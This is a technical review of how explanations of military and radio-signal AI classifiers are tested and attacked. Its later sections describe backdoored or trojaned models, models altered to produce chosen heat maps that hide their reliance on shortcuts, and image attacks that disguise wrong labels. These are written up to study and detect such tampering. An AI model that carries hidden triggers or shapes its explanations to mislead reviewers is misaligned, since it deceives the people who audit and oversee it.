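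One common flaw is a slight error in the transmission frequency. The receiver's frequency is also slightly off, and *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) shows that the recording contains only the difference between the two errors. For example, a transmitter that is 300 Hz too high and a receiver that is 100 Hz too high produce the same 200 Hz difference as a transmitter that is 400 Hz too high and a receiver that is 200 Hz too high. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) warns that a classifier's performance on a very different receiver is hard to guarantee without further work.

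Changes of location and day can also reduce accuracy. In *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer* (2026), accuracy was 100% above 40 dB, but moving to a location with a weaker signal cut it from 91.1% to 66.3%. *Can You Fix My Neural Network?* (2021) describes a device that a network recognised every time on the day of training but only 15% of the time on the next recording day. The paper attributes this drop to the channel.

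AlHazbi and colleagues connected six radios of the same model to a receiver by cable, one at a time, to remove the effects of the wireless channel. Average accuracy was about 30% to 60% when they switched the radios off and on between recordings, and about 99% when they trained and tested a network on separate parts of uninterrupted three-day recordings. They conclude that restarting a radio changes its fingerprint.

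However, the uninterrupted test used only one recording per radio, so the network could have recognized each recording by a state the equipment settled into at startup, rather than recognizing the radio itself. Converting blocks of 100,000 samples into images made the classifier much more robust to restarts. After training on five recordings per radio, it was more than 90% accurate on a recording made after a restart, compared with about 35% for raw samples.

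Some fingerprints may belong to a whole product line. In *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, Han (2026) tested whether a network could recognise the chipset generation of 134 Wi-Fi devices when it had trained only on other devices. The four real generations scored higher than all 999 random groupings of the same sizes. But their score was −0.004 bits, slightly below the zero that guessing from the group sizes would achieve, while the random groupings averaged −0.291. The evidence for a shared family fingerprint therefore rests only on the comparison with random groupings. Han got a similar result with 15 devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system, and notes that where and when each family was recorded could have produced it.

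### Why a heat map may miss the shortcut

A heat map can highlight mud in part of a photograph, but a radio channel usually affects every sample in a recording. A heat map over time can show which samples mattered to the classifier, but it can't separate the transmitter's contribution to a sample from the channel's or the receiver's.

*Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with a built-in explanation. The classifier learns 13 short patterns, each 8, 16 or 32 samples long, and slides them along a 256-sample signal to find the closest matches. The display shows each pattern on top of the stretch it matched. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the explanations are faithful because masking the best-matching stretch reduced accuracy more than masking a random stretch of the same length.

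The test suggests that those stretches mattered to the classifier. But the classifier also uses features from a language model, which the patterns don't explain, and a pattern created by the channel could pass the same test. On ORACLE, a collection of signals from 16 radios, accuracy was 71% at the distances used in training and 18% at new ones, so at least some of what the classifier had learned depended on more than the transmitters. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76% to 7%, about the same as random guessing.

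Testing on a new day, receiver and location exposes this shortcut more directly than a heat map does. Another approach is to use features with a known physical cause. *Towards Robust RF Fingerprint Identification Using Spectral Regrowth and Carrier Frequency Offset* (Xie, Peng and Zhang, 2024) combines two features that an engineer can understand: the transmitter's frequency error and the energy its amplifier spills into neighbouring frequencies. In a small experiment with a single receiver, the method identified 10 Wi-Fi devices with an average accuracy of 92.76% across different channels and five months. *Transmitter Identification via Volterra Series Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025) models the difference between the ideal signal and the one sent. This requires knowing the modulation and reconstructing the ideal signal, which may be difficult with an enemy transmission.

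### Warnings about a single label

Fingerprinting classifiers can be badly over-confident in conditions they weren't trained on. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustAgent-RFF*, looked at labels given with a confidence of at least 0.9 in such conditions. On the ORACLE dataset, 83.9% of these labels were wrong, and on two other datasets 51.9% and 45.4% were wrong.

Their system adds checks that an operator might find easier to use than a heat map. One makes 20 slightly altered copies of the signal, for example with extra noise or a small shift in time, and counts how many keep the same label. If 18 do, the score is 0.9. Another compares the signal's features with the average for the device that the classifier named. If 98% of that device's training signals were closer to the average, the score is 0.02, a sign that the signal is unusual for that device. Two more checks test whether the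 recording conditions and the basic signal statistics resemble those in the training data.

A language model selects which check to run next, and fixed rules then accept the label, reject it or defer the decision. Liu and colleagues report that combining the checks lowered the error rate among the confident labels the system kept. No single check was best on every collection, and they warn that a wrong label can be perfectly stable.

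### Who could use these explanations

*Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, names engineers, network operators and regulators as users. It finds that most work still applies methods developed for images and language directly to radio, and argues that explanations should use terms such as channel quality and modulation patterns. It also cites a classifier whose activation maps looked interpretable even though the classifier relied too heavily on signal power.

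These methods are most clearly useful to engineers, because they can change the training data or record the same transmitter with another receiver. A trained signals analyst could interpret red points on a constellation diagram, but might learn as much from the plain diagram. Someone watching a radar-warning display has little time to study either diagram, and would probably benefit more from a short warning that the signal doesn't resemble the training data.

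These are guesses about what people would find useful. No known study examines operators using explanations of radio-signal classifiers, and none of the experiments described above measured whether an explanation improved anyone's decision.

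## Do these explanations show what the model really used?

Engineers have no correct answer to compare a heat map with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew which pixels mattered to a network would not need the map. Researchers therefore test whether a map behaves as a faithful explanation should. For example, it should change when the network changes, and it should highlight pixels that the network's score depends on. An unfaithful map can still pass any of these tests, and a faithful one can fail.

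### Randomising the network

If a heat map depends on what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on the correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

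Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network was randomized, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the layers, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without training. An operator would see a crisp tank on such a map because the tank is crisp in the picture, whether or not the network used it.

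Passing this test is weak evidence, though. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps of pure noise score very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. A faithful map may also be right to stay similar after randomisation. If the early layers ignore the water behind a fish, randomising only the later layers can't make the water affect the output. In one network whose connections skip layers, randomising a single layer left the outputs largely unchanged, so a faithful map should have changed little too.

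Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients in tests that covered parts of the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tasks on which the two methods did equally well in a modified randomisation test. Randomisation is therefore useful for finding methods whose output may not depend on the network, but it can't rank the others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same tests to detectors.

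### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes parts of an image, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and records the classifier's score after each removal. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test adds the parts to an empty image in the same order, and the score should rise quickly. Nguyen and colleagues give one formula for both:

result = (1/L) × Σ f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

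L is the number of steps and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the classifier's score after step k. In the earlier tank example, the whole picture scored 0.9 and an engineer could cover the turret, hull or background. Three possible rankings give these results:

| Ranking on the map | Scores during deletion | Deletion result (lower is better) | Insertion result (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turret, background, hull | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
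| Background, turret, hull | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Hull, background, turret | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The test correctly scores the first ranking higher, but it doesn't account for the size of the attributions. A map that gives the turret 0.45 and the background 0.35 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.88 and 0.02, as long as both rank the hull last. An operator reading the second map would wrongly conclude that the background hardly mattered. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) adds that deletion and insertion tests don't measure whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one, such as a tank from a self-propelled gun.

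Removing pixels also creates pictures unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large photo collection with a constant colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photos reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, so the first network failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

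The way a test removes image patches can hide the difference between a good heat map and a random one. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heat maps of a breast-scan classifier. When they replaced patches with a black darker than anything in the scans, Grad-CAM's deletion result was 0.347, against 0.355 for a random order. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network, which is possible with a vision transformer, Grad-CAM's result was 0.336, against 0.512 for a random order. They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the type of removal, although the same two methods came first with all four types they tried.

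For detectors, *Explaining What Machines See* describes a deletion measure that multiplies the overlap between the old and new boxes by the new confidence, then divides by the original confidence. Without the division, weak detections look better explained than strong ones. Suppose removing the same pixels halves the confidence of two detections, one from 0.9 to 0.45 and the other from 0.5 to 0.25. Without the division, the second has the lower curve, although both maps did equally well. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) avoids the division because it becomes unstable when the detector barely finds the object again, and instead compares only detections that started with similar confidence.

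### Training again after the removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to distinguish whether removing pixels lowers a network's accuracy because information is lost or because the altered images look strange. Their ROAR (remove and retrain) test replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest with an average colour, in every training and test image, and trains a new network from scratch. The new network can learn to ignore the replacement colour, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels were informative. On three photo collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image did much better.

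But the test measures the accuracy of a new network, not the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose a recogniser relies on turrets, although the tracks would identify a tank equally well. A faithful map highlights the turret. When the turrets are removed from the images, the new network learns to use the tracks and stays accurate, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features, and repeat the test with different amounts removed to look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

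The shape of the highlighted area also affects the test result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heat maps before running the test. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more informative about how the network works, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurry maps highlight solid patches, and removing those destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels does. In one image collection, removing half of each picture as randomly scattered pixels left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate.

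### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can better judge whether an explanation shows what a network used if they give the network a shortcut themselves. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), they labelled pictures of two similar species at random, then added something such as a watermark to every picture with one of the labels, so a network could be accurate only by using the addition. The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A recogniser that labels a truck "civilian" because it has no military marking would pose the same problem, since the map would have nothing to highlight.

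*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives a more encouraging result. The experiment added a small patch to some training pictures of dogs and then to test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs rose, networks mistook more of the patched ships for dogs, and a growing share of the attribution fell on the patch. The method thus located the shortcut and tracked how much the networks relied on it.

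Unlike a unit in the field, the researchers in these experiments know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines the harder case, in which the reviewer doesn't know. One of its tests used a network that had learned to associate a tag on a medical image with an age group, and made maps of images with and without the tag. If a reviewer sees only images without the tag, the maps cannot highlight it.

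### When methods disagree

Engineers sometimes compare several methods and trust a map more if the others agree with it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means two methods ranked everything in the same order, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

Much of this disagreement can occur without any method being wrong. In the tank example, removal and Shapley values gave the turret different attributions because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises engineers to check that both methods explain the same output, use the same regions and baseline, and use enough samples. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement about the model.

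Agreement between explanation methods can also be misleading. If Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both use the same black baseline, both will assign no importance to the black parts of a vehicle, however much the recogniser relied on them.

### Testing the tests on satellite images

A review of about 200 remote-sensing papers found that only 16 measured explanation quality numerically; most of the others judged it by eye. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) cite this figure in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* and ask whether such measures work on remote-sensing images.

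The researchers compared five explanation methods, LIME, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LRP and DeepLIFT. Occlusion slides a covering square across the image. LRP passes the class score back through the layers and divides it according to each part's contribution. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the image's score and a baseline image's score. The researchers applied all five methods to networks that label land cover in three collections: European scenes in ten colour and infrared bands, half-metre colour images from Thailand, Indonesia and India, and four-band images from China. An image can have several labels, such as forest and water.

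They then tested ten measures of explanation quality by adding noise to the images or to the networks' settings. When the noise is too weak to change the label, a good measure should give similar results and keep the methods in the same order. When the noise changes the label, the results should change as well. The reliability score averages four checks of this kind, and a perfect measure would get 1:

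| What the measures test | Measures and reliability |
|---|---|
| Whether the map is stable when the image changes slightly | Local Lipschitz Estimate 0.79, Average Sensitivity 0.68 |
| Whether the map changes for a random network or another class | MPRT 0.68, Random Logit 0.60 |
| Whether the map is simple | Complexity 0.63, Sparseness 0.57 |
| Whether removing highlighted areas lowers the score | IROF 0.60, Faithfulness Estimate 0.56 |
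| Whether the map overlaps the labelled area | Relevance Rank Accuracy 0.52, Top-K Intersection 0.51 |

The overlap measures did worst because one type of land often fills the picture. If the whole picture is forest, every possible map lies within it and gets full marks. The simplicity measures are also unreliable on such images. On a forest image, a map that highlighted all the trees was easy to understand but scored 0.08 for sparseness, while a misleading map that picked out a small patch scored 0.47.

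The removal measures were less reliable because land cover repeats itself. When Klotz and colleagues covered part of a field with a black rectangle, the network's confidence in "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The remaining crops were enough to identify the field, and the black area was unlike anything in the training data. Removing the least important areas first and filling them with the average colour gave IROF a reliability of 0.75 on the European images, compared with 0.61 when removing the most important areas first and painting them black.

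Klotz and colleagues recommend the stability and randomisation measures, and Grad-CAM as a general starting point, though no method was best on every measure. The recommendation is reasonable for comparing maps under noise, but these measures don't establish faithfulness. The most reliable one is:

max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

Average Sensitivity measures how much a method's heat map changes when the image changes slightly. Lower values are better, so a method that drew the same map for every image would get a perfect score of zero. On two of the three collections, maps of random numbers scored better than all five real methods. Klotz and colleagues warn that a reliable measure need not be a valid one.

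Their results also apply only partly to target recognition. A vehicle usually covers a small part of an image, so not every map would overlap it, and removing its turret is more likely to change the score than removing part of a field. But if a recogniser relies on the ground, as several did on the MSTAR radar images, a map that reveals this will do poorly on an overlap measure.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

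Some limits apply however carefully engineers test a method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved one in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are "complete" and "linear", which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its average score for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

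Suppose that an infrared recogniser's score depends only on the brightness of a vehicle's engine deck, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Three networks all give a score of 0 at brightness 0 and 0.6 at brightness 1:

- Network A's score rises steadily and is still rising at 1.
- Network B's score reaches 0.6 at half brightness and then stays level.
- Network C's score reaches 0.9 at half brightness and is falling at 1.

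A complete method must give the engine deck an attribution of 0.6 in all three cases. Yet a slightly hotter engine would raise A's score, leave B's unchanged and lower C's. An operator can't tell from the attribution which of these would happen.

The theorem generalises this. A user wants to tell from an attribution whether a model behaves in one way near the image or in another, such as rising or falling. If p₀ is the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model of the first kind, and p₁ the lowest for any of the second, then:

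p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside that range. Second, the possible models include ones that combine any behaviour near the image with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet the second condition.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed across all such models, and attributions may be more reliable for a particular trained network. It doesn't show that every attribution is wrong, or that attributions fail to divide up the score as intended. It also doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour common methods recover exactly, or to plain gradients, which correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs also remains possible. Bilodeau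 and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs could detect whether a model with a limited rate of change responds to any of ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also affects models that were not specially constructed. On three image collections, SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and LIME were all close to random guessing at predicting how the score would respond to changes in single pixels. An operator is more likely to ask about a turret or a field than about one pixel, so these results may be too pessimistic for larger regions. An engineer can measure the effect of covering or replacing a larger region directly, by making the change and running the recogniser again.

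### Three mistakes in verifying a target

A map centred on the vehicle doesn't show that the label is right. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) gives an example in which maps for "big nose" and "pointy nose" both highlight the nose. Maps for two types of armoured vehicle may likewise both highlight the turret. The operator learns that the recogniser used the turret, but not whether it identified the turret correctly. A second map for the runner-up label would help reveal this ambiguity, but wouldn't show which label is right.

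A label can be correct even when its map highlights the background. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can miss the target and still be faithful if the model relies on the surroundings, and the surroundings may be good evidence. Suppose a recogniser labels 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, and its maps highlight the background for 30% of the correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Of the 330 labels with such maps, 270 are correct and 60 (18%) are wrong. Such a map is a reason to check the vehicle again, especially in unfamiliar terrain, but rejecting all 330 labels would discard far more correct labels than wrong ones.

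For the same reason, disagreement with an expert doesn't show that a map is unfaithful. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which all seven methods did significantly worse than radiologists. This is a serious fault if a doctor wants the map to point out disease. But if the network was using something else in the image, a faithful map should have missed the disease.

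The third mistake is to treat a clean map as evidence of clear reasoning. The map's outline may come from the picture itself, as with guided backpropagation, or from smoothing and enlargement. A supplier that chooses the neatest-looking method may therefore hide the recogniser's faults without meaning to.

Heat maps can still help people find simple shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes radiologists using them to check whether a model was relying on side markers, arrows or image borders in lung scans. People recognise these features immediately, so the map doesn't need to be pixel-accurate to reveal them. The same survey reports that more complex shortcuts remain difficult to detect with standard tools. Heat maps are therefore easiest to justify as a way to find possible shortcuts to test. If many maps highlight the corner of the image,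 an engineer can remove the corner and measure the effect. An operator with one map and no time to run that test has much weaker evidence.

### Do written reasons match the computation?

A written explanation can describe the picture correctly but misstate what the model used. For example, "It has a turret" may be true of the vehicle even if the recogniser responded to the mud. Comparing the explanation with the image won't reveal this error, so testers have to change the image and see whether the label changes.

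Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two measures for explanations that select part of an input. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when that part disappears, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only that part remains, and a smaller fall is better. Both could apply to a written reason that names something visible. Suppose a picture scores 0.9 for "tank", and an engineer tests two possible reasons:

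| Reason | Score without it | Score with nothing else | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turret | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Mud | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Comprehensiveness ranks "mud" as the more faithful reason, while sufficiency ranks "turret" higher. "Because it has a turret" could mean that the turret was enough to produce the label or that the label depended on it. Shanklin and colleagues show that accepted measures can rank the same reasons in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which measure to use, and that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. An operator who wants to know whether the model would give the same label on different ground needs the model's score with the mud removed.

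*Saliency-R1* (2026) aims to make vision-language models' reasoning more faithful by training them with a reward based on heat maps. It ran deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 images from each of three collections, measuring how likely the model was to produce its original response as pixels were removed or added. On one collection, removing the top 5% of pixels ranked by its maps gave a deletion result 5.46% lower than the next best method's. This is evidence that those pixels affected the response, but it doesn't show that the reasons given in the response produced the answer. The same pixels could have led the model to choose "tank" first and then write a standard description of one.

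No known study has tested whether a military target recogniser's written reasons match its computation. A basic test would be to paint out the turret in images where the written reasons included one. If the label stayed the same and the reasons still included a turret, that reason could not have come from the edited image.

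## Can an adversary make a wrong recognition look correctly explained?

Explanations can mislead by accident, but an enemy may also want to make them misleading. The enemy has four main ways to do this:

| Threat | What the enemy changes | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved explanation | The image | Correct | Highlights the wrong thing |
| Disguised error | The image | Wrong | Looks normal |
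| Tampered model | The model, before delivery | Correct, at least in ordinary tests | Can hide what the model uses |
| Decoy | The scene in front of the sensor | Wrong | Faithful and convincing |

An adversary may benefit from moving the explanation of a correct label, because an operator who sees the map highlight a hedge instead of the tank may reject a real target. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, write that a false explanation can waste an analyst's time or reinforce a wrong decision, which would be worse than no explanation.

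### Why the map can move when the label doesn't

Many heat maps are based on gradients, which measure how steeply the model's score changes as each pixel changes. Two nearly identical images can have almost the same score but very different gradients.

Suppose a recogniser measures the evidence for "tank" in the turret and in the mud, and its score is the larger of the two. In one image the turret gives 0.90 and the mud 0.89. The score is 0.90, and a gradient map highlights only the turret, because a tiny change to the mud would not change the score. A faint alteration to the image then lowers the turret's evidence to 0.88. The score is now 0.89, and the map highlights only the mud.

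Real networks have many such switching points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the score of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces joined at kinks. The slope is constant within each piece and can jump at a kink, even though the score is continuous.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, put a limit on the movement for networks without sharp kinks:

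‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ λ × d(p, q)

Here p and q are two images with the same score, and h is the gradient map, scaled to a standard length. All the images with that score form a surface. λ is the surface's sharpest curvature in the area, and d is the distance between the two images along it. The map can therefore change a lot if the surface bends sharply, or if two images that look alike are far apart along it. At a kink the curvature has no limit, so the formula doesn't limit how much the map can change.

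Methods that cover whole regions compare scores instead of slopes. In the invented example, the turret's Shapley value would fall only from 0.455 to 0.44, and the mud's would rise from 0.445 to 0.45. Faint alterations should therefore change these maps less, but experiments show that they can still change them.

### Attacks on the image

*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an early demonstration by Ghorbani and colleagues, who shifted heat maps to irrelevant parts of an image with changes too faint to see. Dombrowski and colleagues chose the new map in advance, for example giving a picture of a dog the heat map of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and every label stayed the same. The network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Three other networks gave similar results.

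An attack that also changes the label is more dangerous. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) altered 1,000 photographs that two networks had classified correctly, so that each network would give a wrong label of their choice while the heat map stayed close to the original. They attacked four types of explanation, including one that hides parts of the image, and got the chosen label in 96% to 100% of cases. The highlighted areas overlapped the original ones by more than half on average for all four types, whereas an ordinary attack on the label alone usually changed the heat map enough to reveal the attack. Their method also deceived a prize-winning skin cancer classifier.

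These experiments gave the attacker full access to the network and its explanation method, but some later attacks need less. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack that disrupts explanations without access to the model's internals and without significantly changing its prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes one that uses only partial access to redirect the heat maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It reports that the attack works across several network designs and explanation methods.

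### Smoothing, comparing and retraining

Dombrowski and colleagues undid their own manipulation by smoothing the network's kinks when they calculated the map. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas averaging the maps of noisy copies of the image usually takes 10 to 50 of each. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but the researchers found this substantially harder.

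A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it can look much better than it is. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that compares the network's labels for an image and for a simplified copy. One version, which blurred the image slightly, caught about 99% of their altered images. After they adapted the attack to this version, it caught 17% or fewer.

Another defence is to compare several explanation methods. Zhang and colleagues found that an image altered to deceive one type of explanation often failed to deceive another. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 explanation methods, and a defender could pick among them at random, so the attacker would have to guess which to prepare for. But methods often disagree about unaltered images too, so an alarm based on disagreement would need testing on them first. Otherwise, it could go off so often that operators ignored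 it.

Developers can also attack their own model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Hahnemann and colleagues tested this against five kinds of attack on Grad-CAM. The ordinary version, which ignores the explanations, worked better than defences designed to protect them, and took about a sixth as long as the versions they had extended to cover explanations. However, all the defences lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 22 percentage points, a large loss for a system that may never be attacked. A recogniser that was 95% accurate would fall to between 73% and 90%.

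### A model that arrives already compromised

A supplier, or someone who has infiltrated one, can change the model itself. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that an attacker can alter a model to produce almost any chosen heat map without changing its class probabilities on any of the data. A buyer who tested only the labels would find nothing wrong. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trains networks to produce misleading Grad-CAM maps, and proposes a more resistant map based on the model's whole decision instead of one class's score.

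Explanation methods that need no access to the model's internals have a similar weakness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a model that discriminated between people on real data, while LIME and Kernel SHAP attributed its decisions to harmless features. A supplier could in principle use the same approach to hide a recogniser's reliance on mud.

A poisoned model contains a backdoor, also called a trojan. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a coloured patch, and then gives the label the attacker chose. A heat map of an image without the trigger shows nothing suspicious.

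Sun, Agarwal and Kolter tested whether explanation tools could help people find poisoned classifiers. Their work linked DARPA's explanation programme with the TrojAI programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Their paper, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), describes an interactive tool from Carnegie Mellon University that shows what kinds of image changes push a classifier towards another label. When the classifier is poisoned, the altered images often contain dense spots of colour related to the trigger, and the user can test whether those spots change the label of other images.

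Three groups of five people with a computer science background judged whether classifiers were poisoned. Those with the tool were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw a simpler version of the altered pictures and 52% for those who saw heat maps of clean images. The groups were tiny, the classifiers came from TrojAI's practice round, and the tool works only for triggers in the form of a patch. But the large gap fits the explanation that heat maps failed because the clean images didn't contain the trigger.

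Sun and colleagues also found that patches other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor at least as effectively, so enemies who had no part in poisoning a recogniser may still be able to exploit it. Turek reports that a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020, and recommends automated screening followed by human review.

Automated detectors have improved since then. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes ODSCAN, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. On 594 object detectors, about half of them poisoned, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers. Another TrojAI method feeds gradients, which many heat maps are computed from, to a second network that checks for signs of poisoning. It worked very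 well on software agents in a simple simulated world, where a poisoned agent lacked the usual negative response to lava.

A reconstructed trigger would be more useful if people could recognise it. One TrojAI team used an image generator to make its reconstructions clearer and entered them in a 2024 competition, where 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. Of these people, 82% identified a smiley face and 92% a clownfish, but only 17% identified a strawberry. No more than 27% identified any trigger that changed the texture of the whole image.

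Clean models caused many false alarms because they had learned shortcuts that worked like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that an attacker can exploit them too. If a radar recogniser relies on the ground around a vehicle, finding that shortcut therefore matters more than deciding whether it is a training fault or a security hole. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved, so a unit that finds one may have to replace the model.

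### From altered pixels to altered vehicles

Most laboratory attacks change the image after the camera has recorded it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the think tank RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an enemy would need access to the military network to do this, and could do worse things with that access. Without it, the enemy has to change the object itself, with paint, stickers or reflectors. The researchers conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, partly because there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide them.

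They also list the attacker's need for detailed knowledge as an obstacle, but their own experiment suggests it may be a modest one. They attacked a small image classifier that was 73% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, and to 18% when the attacker knew nothing about its design or training data. The attack was digital and aimed only to change the predicted labels, so it is weak evidence about attacks that use physical objects or target explanations.

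Physical attacks have to work from many distances and angles. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) notes that researchers often ignore whether an attack could be produced on a real vehicle. On radar, *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated reflectors in a scene and fooled recognisers 99.2% of the time when the attacker knew the viewing angles. It leaves improving attacks on unknown models to future work. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) caused missed targets, false alarms and low confidence, but it is a step towards a physical attack, as its title suggests.

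These radar attacks target the recogniser's output, not its explanation, but explanations can help the attacker. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) used Grad-CAM to show which parts of a radar image a recogniser relied on, including the background, and designed its attack to exploit them.

To disguise a recognition error in the field, an enemy would have to alter a vehicle so that it produced both a wrong label and a normal-looking explanation map as the sensor moved past. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) notes that Grad-CAM often highlights an ordinary adversarial patch, which could alert the operator, but that some later patches avoid being highlighted. The paper also develops a single alteration that deceives both the classifier and the explanation across many images, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each image. However, a pattern added to a digital image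 doesn't have to keep working through mud, shadow and distance, as one on a vehicle would. No known experiment has disguised an error in this way with a physical target and a military recogniser.

### A good decoy needs no attack on the explanation

An inflatable tank has a turret and a barrel. If a recogniser labels it "tank" because of these features, a faithful heat map will highlight them. The nearest stored examples will be real tanks, and a written explanation might correctly mention the turret. These explanations can accurately describe the model's decision, but they don't show whether the object is a real tank, which is what the operator needs to know.

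Decoys are already common. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express) describes dummy weapons left in plain view near real ones that are much better hidden. *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins* (UNN, 2026) reports that some false firing positions with mannequins are meant to distract drones that use machine vision. None of these reports measures how often a recogniser was fooled, and RAND's study left decoys for future work.

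Suppose a recogniser finds 20 real launchers and 20 decoys, and the heat maps look equally good for both. After studying all 40 maps, the operator still has only an even chance of picking a real launcher. If a second sensor, such as an infrared camera, detects a warm engine in 80% of the real launchers and 10% of the decoys, choosing among the warm objects raises that chance to 89%, because 16 of the 18 are real.

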